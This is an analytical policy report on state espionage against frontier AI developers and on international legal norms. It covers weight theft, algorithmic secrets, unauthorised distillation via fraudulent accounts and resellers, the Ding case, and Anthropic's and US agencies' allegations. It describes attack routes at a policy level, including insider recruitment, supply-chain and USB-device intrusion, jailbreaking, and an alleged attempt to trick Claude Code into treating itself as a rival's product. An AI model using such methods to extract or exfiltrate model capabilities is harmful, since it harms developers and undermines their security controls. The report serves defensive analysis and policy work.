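# International norms for AI security and against state espionage on AI research

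## What needs protecting, and what a norm would do

International norms for AI security are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how states should treat one another's advanced AI systems and the research behind them. They mainly address espionage, the secret taking of models, methods or data by or for a foreign government. To counter it, governments can agree with the likely thieves that certain things are off limits, or with other likely victims to guard what they hold to a common standard.

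The subject is mostly frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few private companies build these models, so state espionage largely targets commercial firms rather than ministries or weapons laboratories.

### What a foreign state might take

The most direct target is the file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, attributes the appeal of stealing them partly to cost. Developers reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million training Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the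 model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but may be able to work it out from the weights. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

RAND counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many are ordinary intrusions that exploit an unpatched program, a stolen password, or a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine. An insider may sell access or give it up under blackmail, and a foreign intelligence service may get its own candidate hired. Attackers can also get in through the software a developer builds on or the vendors who service its equipment. Some of the tools are inexpensive, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

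Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training models, can be worth more than any single model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method can improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one working model. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A rival who had learned of it before publication would have had an advantage in each later generation of models.

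Some of these secrets fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences that an employee can memorise, mention at a party or leave on a screen where a stranger can read them. A foreign competitor can also acquire this knowledge by hiring a researcher who has it. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence operations, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. Their ratings rest on professional judgement, since nobody outside the intelligence services has a full count of cases.

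The remaining asset is a model's behaviour, and a rival can copy much of it without access to the model file or contact with an employee. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This is ordinary practice when done with permission, and companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged this while accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's Claude models without permission.

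Distillation extracts a model's capabilities through paid accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the routes. A distiller can query a model through the developer's own programming interface, a cloud provider, or a reseller that hides who is asking. Distillers also use grey-market proxy services, and teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

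It is disputed whether unauthorised distillation counts as theft. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* (November 2026). Reuters also reported that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) loosely describes it as partly reconstructing the original weights. The same essay does note that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model purely by querying it. RAND treats that attack, model extraction, as separate from distillation.

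A defence that works for one asset may do nothing for another. If a developer moves its weights to an isolated network and lets staff use them only through a narrow interface, the people who devised the training method can still disclose it, and customers still receive outputs that can be used for distillation. If the developer vets its researchers and divides their work so that nobody knows the whole training method, a hacker may still find a neglected copy of the weights. Closing suspicious accounts slows distillation but does not stop a bribed engineer from leaking secrets.

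Securing weights also helps protect secrets, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat weight security as the minimum and add further measures for secrets.

### How long a copy takes

The defender's main advantage in protecting weights is their size, because large files take longer to copy. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

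So how long it takes to steal a file depends on the bandwidth available. A security team has some chance to notice a day-long transfer and cut the connection, but a thirteen-minute transfer may finish before anyone has read the alert.

Defenders can cap how much data leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the 1-terabyte file would take 100 days if the thief could not compress the weights and used the entire allowance. Some of that allowance is needed to send answers to paying customers, but text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so a developer that compresses its outputs can set a tighter cap without cutting customers off. RAND's experts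 argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

A cap of this sort offers little protection against distillation. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed. If each answer ran to a thousand words, or roughly 6 kilobytes, the total would be about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the example file, and all of it would go out as ordinary sales to customers. A cap also can't protect an algorithmic secret short enough to explain in a conversation.

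### RAND's five security levels

Companies and governments need some way to say how well a model is protected, and against whom. The most relevant scale here comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should stop most operations of the matching class.

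| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access |
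| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Serious state espionage begins at OC4. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations of that class a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that such a country cares about most. AI Frontiers describes an attack at that level in which hackers probe the network while recruiters approach staff and other specialists tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre.

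Higher security levels demand much more of the defender. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and fewer people with access to the weights. SL4 requires four layers, and limits built into hardware at critical points rather than enforced by software alone. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 or defend an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop.

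The scale summarizes expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The scale also does not specify which models should have which level, which depends on what a model can do and whether others can get the same capability elsewhere.

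The security-level scale also covered only weights at first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, and protecting those secrets burdens far more people. Sella Nevo, lead author on the 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules for weights would affect only small groups, since most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights. Protecting algorithmic secrets at the top level could mean travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even on-site living quarters for the researchers involved.

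### Terms for state theft

A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. For example, no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and most governments expect that none will, even though no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans such weapons.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems and help an army break into someone else's.

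Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion. Investigators might trace a break-in at an AI company to servers that a foreign intelligence unit has used before. Their government can then name the unit in public, or keep the finding to itself.

Governments often treat commercial espionage differently from security espionage. In commercial espionage, a state steals business secrets to benefit its own companies. For example, an intelligence service might steal a training method from a foreign developer and give it to a domestic one, which uses it to build a cheaper product. Security espionage serves military, diplomatic or intelligence purposes. The same service might break into the same developer to learn what the foreign army's new AI system can do.

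This distinction is harder to apply to AI. Model weights are a commercial product and may also be a military asset, so the same theft can serve both purposes, and investigators who identify the thief may still not know the motive.

### Restraining the thief, or guarding the goods

A restraint agreement binds the state that might steal. State A promises not to steal weights from companies in state B, and usually wants the same promise in return. The agreement can cover secrets that researchers know as well as files on a server. But it depends on conditions the victim does not control: state A has to accept the rule, someone has to be able to tell when it breaks the rule, and it has to face consequences when it does.

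A protection agreement is made between potential victims. They might promise to hold weights at a certain security level, warn one another of attacks, or vet staff to a common standard. None of this needs the thief's consent. If two allied countries host copies of the same model, one at SL4 and the other at SL2, a capable criminal group will target the SL2 copy. Raising that copy to SL4 immediately makes the first country's model safer too. The partners can also inspect each other's data centres, whereas they can hardly inspect a rival's intelligence service.

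In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the two tasks separately at the national level. The leaders and experts they consulted ranked a strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as most important, followed by better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone, which is also the basic case for pooling defences across borders. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell security services and could profit from the recommendations.

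Mutual duties also make strict security less of a competitive disadvantage. Strict security slows research, so a developer that adopts it alone may fall behind. A common standard spreads the burden, although each partner still has a reason to promise more than it delivers. The standard can only be as good as the available defences. If no one can reach SL5, an agreement among allies to reach it will not stop a state's highest-priority operation. In that case a restraint agreement, if it held, would add protection that better defences could not.

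Potential victims can do much to counter unauthorised distillation, whether or not Beijing ever accepts that it is theft. The US agencies describe campaigns that spread their queries over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks an account. A company that closes accounts on its own therefore pushes some of the traffic to its competitors. If providers tell each other what a campaign looks like, they can close several routes together.

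## Documented theft and disputed copying of AI research

The public evidence that foreign states take AI research varies in strength. One case has gone through a criminal trial, where defence lawyers could challenge the evidence. Most of the rest consists of claims by governments, which may hold intelligence they won't publish, or by companies, which see only their own systems and compete with the firms they accuse. Accounts from unnamed insiders are weaker still, as are suspicions that nobody has tied to a known incident.

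### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the computing systems Google uses to train large AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, as Business Today reported in *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

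The files covered the hardware and software used to train AI models, but no finished model. They included designs for Google's own AI chips and a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A rival with these plans could build a better training centre but would still need to develop a model.

Ding's links to China were mostly commercial. While he was copying files, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his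 Google badge to make it seem he was at the office.

The link to the Chinese state was weaker. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits experts from abroad, and wrote that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The US Justice Department argued that he meant to benefit organisations controlled by the Chinese government, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

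US law treats this kind of conduct as two crimes. Theft of trade secrets requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage carries heavier penalties and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

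Less than seven months after that conviction, on 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the seven trade-secret counts stand but found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to the Shanghai programme until months after that period ended.

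On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned his business network of five Chinese entities in October. The US government was therefore still treating the theft as a foreign policy matter two months after the judge threw out the espionage counts.

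In the best-tested case on record, Ding stole from his employer for a start-up that he hoped to run, and prosecutors could not establish the state connection. The partial acquittal doesn't prove that Beijing had no interest in the files, because the verdict depended on whether prosecutors could prove beyond reasonable doubt what Ding knew and intended.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The larger dispute concerns distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was still trying to distil American models. Defense One (2026) quoted the letter's reference to "new, obfuscated methods".

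Anthropic gave far more detail that month. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported, it attributed over 13 million to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (less than one percent) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

A small number of exchanges can still be useful if the questions are well chosen. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which yields worked examples for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against a checklist, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. In addition, DeepSeek collected replies to politically sensitive questions, worded so that Chinese censors would accept them. A company preparing a product for the Chinese market would want such replies whether or not a government agency had asked for them.

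Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence through network addresses and the technical data attached to each request. Some of that data led to individual DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

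The claims are specific, and other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of them. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders cannot check the counts. Counting is also difficult because the traffic came through resellers who served other customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

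A "fraudulent" account shows that someone evaded Anthropic's restrictions, but not necessarily that they were distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so even a programmer there who only wants help with some code has to hide their location. Evidence of distillation has to come from the pattern of requests. Anthropic looked for hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical prompts in coordination, all aimed at one narrow skill.

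Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, this time against Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by The Standard (2026). The operators wanted Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out tasks over many steps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

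If the traffic was spread evenly, each account sent about 26 requests a day over those 45 days, which an ordinary programmer could easily do. A provider that checks accounts one at a time would see little wrong, although the accounts together sent about 640,000 requests a day.

Anthropic, the source of the numbers, also had an interest in how Washington read the letter because it wants its competitors restrained. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was asking the government for protection against distillation, which current export controls do not provide. Anthropic's interest does not make its numbers wrong.

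### What the US government has asserted

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his description of tens of thousands of proxy accounts and of jailbreaking (using prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Kratsios said the government had information about the campaigns, but he did not name any companies.

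He also chose his words about China carefully, accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" in the passage that PC Gamer reproduced. Axios, in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), called them "China-backed actors", which implies state support that he did not allege in that passage. Axios also said the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions over model theft, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

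TechRadar (2026) reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. If Anthropic's dates are right, none of this stopped Alibaba's alleged campaign, which began the day before the memo and ran for another six weeks.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published their joint advisory. They added StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had already accused.

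| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the three agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since at least late 2024 to train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Campaigns since at least mid-2025; Claude Fable 5 data used for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Distillation in late 2025 to improve its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Distillation in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
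| StepFun | None published | Distillation in late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | None published | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 |

The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already said that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

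The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but parts of this account are hard to reconcile with the dates. GPT-5 is on the list but came out in August 2025, after the stated period had ended and too late to have trained the original R1, which came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of its models that DeepSeek released later.

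The agencies also grouped together quite different kinds of behaviour. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt, so nobody needs a false account to use it. They reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its own software, as paying customers do. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product, which is much harder to explain as normal use.

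The agencies described the Chinese state's role in the campaigns in two short phrases: "likely with Chinese government awareness" in their summary, and later "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for odds of about 55 to 80 percent, so if the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. Neither phrase mentions an order, payment or request from any official.

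The Next Web, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies were cautious on this point but detailed about technique. Saying that Chinese officials knew of the campaigns also claims little, because by September 2026 they had been answering these accusations in public for months and could have learned of them from a newspaper. The agencies date the campaigns to late 2024, so they may have meant that officials knew earlier or more directly.

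The agencies also gave providers signs to look for, such as accounts that run without idle periods and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs and the suggested responses, which include routing suspected accounts to weaker models without telling the customer. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer would then get worse answers and never learn why. The objection is fair, because a busy company that runs automated software at night could show some of the same signs.

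### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September that the charges had no basis in fact or law, according to a translation National Law Review published in *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that helps models learn efficiently and brings the benefits of AI to developing countries, and said that developers everywhere use it, including American developers.

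The ministry also accused Washington of double standards. It said that Chinese developers share open-source models with the world, and that American companies' own reports show those companies distil Chinese models extensively. It named no company or report. Even if the claim is true, developers who release open-source models have given others permission to build on them, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not done.

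The ministry criticized American motives most strongly. It argued that the United States, by having security agencies back the complaints of individual companies, was using state power to interfere in normal business, suppress competition and keep a monopoly on computing power and data. It also considered American user agreements that exclude whole regions an abuse of market position. It offered government talks on equal terms, but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

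Other officials responded similarly. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had called the White House memo "pure slander" in April. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

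The Commerce Ministry denied "industrial-scale" distillation but spent most of its statement defending distillation in general, which the US agencies also accept as a legitimate technique. It did not mention false accounts, proxy resellers or the traces that Anthropic said led to named staff. Its closest response to these allegations was its complaint about regional restrictions, which implies that the rules the companies evaded were unfair. The two governments therefore disagree much less about whether Chinese developers used American models in this way than about whether they were entitled to.

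### China's own complaints and precautions

China also says it is a victim of espionage. In December 2024 its national computer emergency team accused a US intelligence agency of hacking a Chinese institute that designs advanced materials and a large Chinese smart energy and digital information company to steal trade secrets. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time. Like the American accusations, these are a government's assertions about its rival, and neither case involved a developer of frontier AI.

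Chinese authorities also seem to worry that their researchers could leak secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, because they feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources. They suggest that China worries as much as American security experts do about people leaking algorithmic secrets.

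### The OpenAI intrusion and the silence about weights

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. These details count as algorithmic secrets as this report uses the term, but nobody outside the company knows how valuable they were.

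No public evidence ties the intrusion to a state. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. The executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the FBI or the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, warned the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign actors from stealing its secrets, but his warning did not identify the hacker.

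No foreign state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. That leak became known because the person responsible published the file, whereas a spy would have good reason to keep a theft secret.

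The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice may stay silent out of fear for its reputation or its customers, and OpenAI kept an intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year. A government that learns of a theft through its own spies may stay silent to protect them. The thief can also run a stolen model on closed networks, where outsiders can't compare it with the original.

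But silence isn't evidence of theft either. RAND estimated only how many serious operations leading states could mount, at over a hundred a year each. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against theft, because Alibaba would have had little reason to collect 28.8 million answers through false accounts if it had possessed Claude's weights. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which could hold stolen weights without sharing them with any company.

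### States, companies and competitors

No public case involving an AI developer amounts to proven espionage by a state. Prosecutors could prove only that Ding stole for his own commercial ends. OpenAI believed its intruder was a private individual. The distillation campaigns have the most evidence after the Ding case, and both Anthropic and the US agencies attribute them to companies.

Most of that copying is best described as commercial conduct that the Chinese government tolerates. The US agencies think Beijing probably knew about it, and Beijing has publicly defended the technique and attacked the rules that Chinese companies allegedly broke. Tolerating the copying falls short of sponsoring it, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese intelligence service planned a campaign or received its results.

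Some of the disputed copying is ordinary competition. Developers everywhere study rival products, build on published models and distil with permission. The larger campaigns fall outside that category because they used false identities and resellers that hide the customer. Some of the traffic through those resellers surely came from people who only wanted to use a good model that nobody would sell them, but it is impossible to say how much without the logs.

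State espionage could account for a larger share of actual theft and copying than of the known cases, because it is harder to detect. Developers can count distillation because it passes through their own servers and billing systems, while a competent intelligence service tries to leave no trace. Nobody can estimate the true share of state espionage from public sources. The known cases do suggest that a ban on spying by government agencies would be too narrow. To cover most of the documented copying, an agreement would also have to oblige governments to restrain their companies.

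## What international law says about stealing research

No treaty forbids states from spying on one another in peacetime. Almost every state punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law, and many of them also send spies abroad. An intelligence officer who copies a foreign company's model weights probably commits a crime in the victim's country, but the officer's government may not have broken any international rule.

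### Spying in peacetime

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which binds all states. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's top lawyer, argued that neither source prohibits espionage as such. There is no anti-espionage treaty, he said, and states spy too often for a customary ban to exist. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reproduces his remarks.

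The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by legal experts convened by the same centre, reaches a similar conclusion. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by a state "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. The manual is not legally binding, but government lawyers often use it as a starting point.

If an intelligence officer enters another country under a false name and plugs a device into a server to copy an AI model's weights, the officer's service has acted on foreign soil without consent. Most lawyers regard that as a breach of sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. If diplomats run the operation from their embassy, they also breach the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires them to respect local law and use the embassy only for diplomatic work. It is much harder to classify an operation in which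 the officer stays at home and quietly copies the weights over the internet.

Governments and scholars disagree about whether a cyber intrusion that only copies data breaches the target state's sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual favoured requiring some harmful effect on that state's territory. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) found no such requirement in customary law, but also found it unclear whether every unauthorised intrusion is a breach.

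*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), an article in a Harvard law journal, takes a stricter view. It argues that the general rule on sovereignty never required harm, so anyone who claims that espionage violates sovereignty only when it causes harm must prove that states have changed the rule. It also argues that the views states have published do not prove this. The article relies heavily on a 2024 statement by the African Union, whose 55 members consider it unlawful for a state to gain any unauthorised access to computer systems in another state.

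A state that accepts the strict rule can still argue that customary law makes an exception for spying. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, treats this as a separate question. A minority of the Tallinn experts believed in such an exception, but the legal scholars Navarrete and Buchan reject it. They argue that custom grows out of what states do openly and claim a right to do, whereas states spy in secret and rarely claim a right to do so when caught.

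A weakness of the strict view is that victims seldom call spying illegal. Ney pointed out that many states had stayed silent about publicly known intrusions into foreign networks. More states now take a position. The EU told a UN meeting in July 2026 that over 100 states, alone or jointly, had published their views on how international law applies online, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). But at the same meeting Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, put sovereignty first on a list of questions that still need discussion.

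The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, yet its view of sovereignty gives them little protection. In 2021 it told the UN that remote operations on computers in another country are not automatically unlawful, and that this is clearest when they have little or no effect there. A foreign service that copied an American model without damaging anything could use the same argument. A stricter rule would also restrict American operations in foreign networks, which Paul Ney was defending as the Defense Department's general counsel.

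China has the opposite difficulty. It has long promoted sovereignty over cyberspace. At the July meeting it presented a paper on "digital sovereignty", which includes each state's right to choose its own AI technology, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай представи документ за глобално управление на киберпространството пред ООН*. If sovereignty over networks is as strong as China maintains, a Chinese intelligence service that breaks into an American data centre violates American sovereignty.

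### Trade secrets under TRIPS

The main binding text on trade secrets is the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS. It dates from 1994 and binds all WTO members, including the United States, China and Russia. Article 39 requires members to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their confidential information by dishonest commercial means. To be protected, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

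According to a footnote, dishonest practices include breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading someone else to commit either. They also include a third party's acquisition of information if that party knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, that the supplier got it through such practices.

Unpublished training methods and weights on a guarded server fit this description well. A developer that forgets a copy of its weights on a poorly protected machine may have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps.

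Copyright gives less protection. TRIPS requires members to protect computer code as a literary work, but excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts. A rival infringes copyright if it copies a developer's training code, but not if it learns the method and writes its own code. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, since a training run, not a person, produces them.

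TRIPS mainly obliges governments to provide remedies in their own courts. Members must make effective enforcement available and treat foreigners no worse than their own nationals. China must therefore let an American developer sue a Chinese company for stealing its secrets, but Article 39 does not explicitly ban China's intelligence services from stealing them from a server in California. CCDCOE reports that there is no international consensus on whether a state that promises to protect secrets breaks that promise when it steals them.

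It is also unclear whether the victim can sue the spying state. States generally have immunity in one another's courts, but many countries make an exception for commercial acts. Erica Häger and Carolina Dackö, writing for the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, argue that economic espionage can qualify as a commercial act, which would let a company sue the state in an ordinary court.

### The G20 pledge

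In a statement that is not legally binding, the leaders of the G20 (2015) affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) The pledge expressly covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. China and Russia, both G20 members, accepted it. President Obama said that the United States had drafted the norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The United States and China had made a similar promise to each other two months earlier.

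The wording has large gaps for AI research. It applies only to theft by computer, so an intelligence service that recruits a researcher and learns a training method in conversation has not broken it. It does not apply to theft for military purposes. The leaders also did not define "theft" or "support", or create a body to hear complaints.

The United States had wanted more than a political promise, and its 2011 cyber strategy aimed to build an international environment in which states recognise the theft of intellectual property as unlawful. CCDCOE reports that, in the prevailing opinion, the pledges have not become customary law.

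### The UN's eleven norms

The UN's eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace come from a 2015 report by a group of government experts. They are voluntary and meant for all UN members. Under them, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. States should also help one another after attacks, protect the supply chain of digital products, report software flaws responsibly and respect human rights online, including privacy. None of the norms deals with economic espionage.

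Under one norm that comes close to covering research theft, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts online. In July 2026, however, South Africa told the UN meeting that a cyber operation is wrongful only when it is attributable to a state and breaches an international obligation. On that reading, the norm does not apply if copying the weights breaches no obligation, or if a private company copied them without state direction.

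States have since given the norms a permanent forum without extending them to trade secrets. After four years of negotiation, a UN working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to create a permanent mechanism (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The new Global Mechanism held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. It inherited the eleven norms and a consensus rule that lets any state block a decision, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

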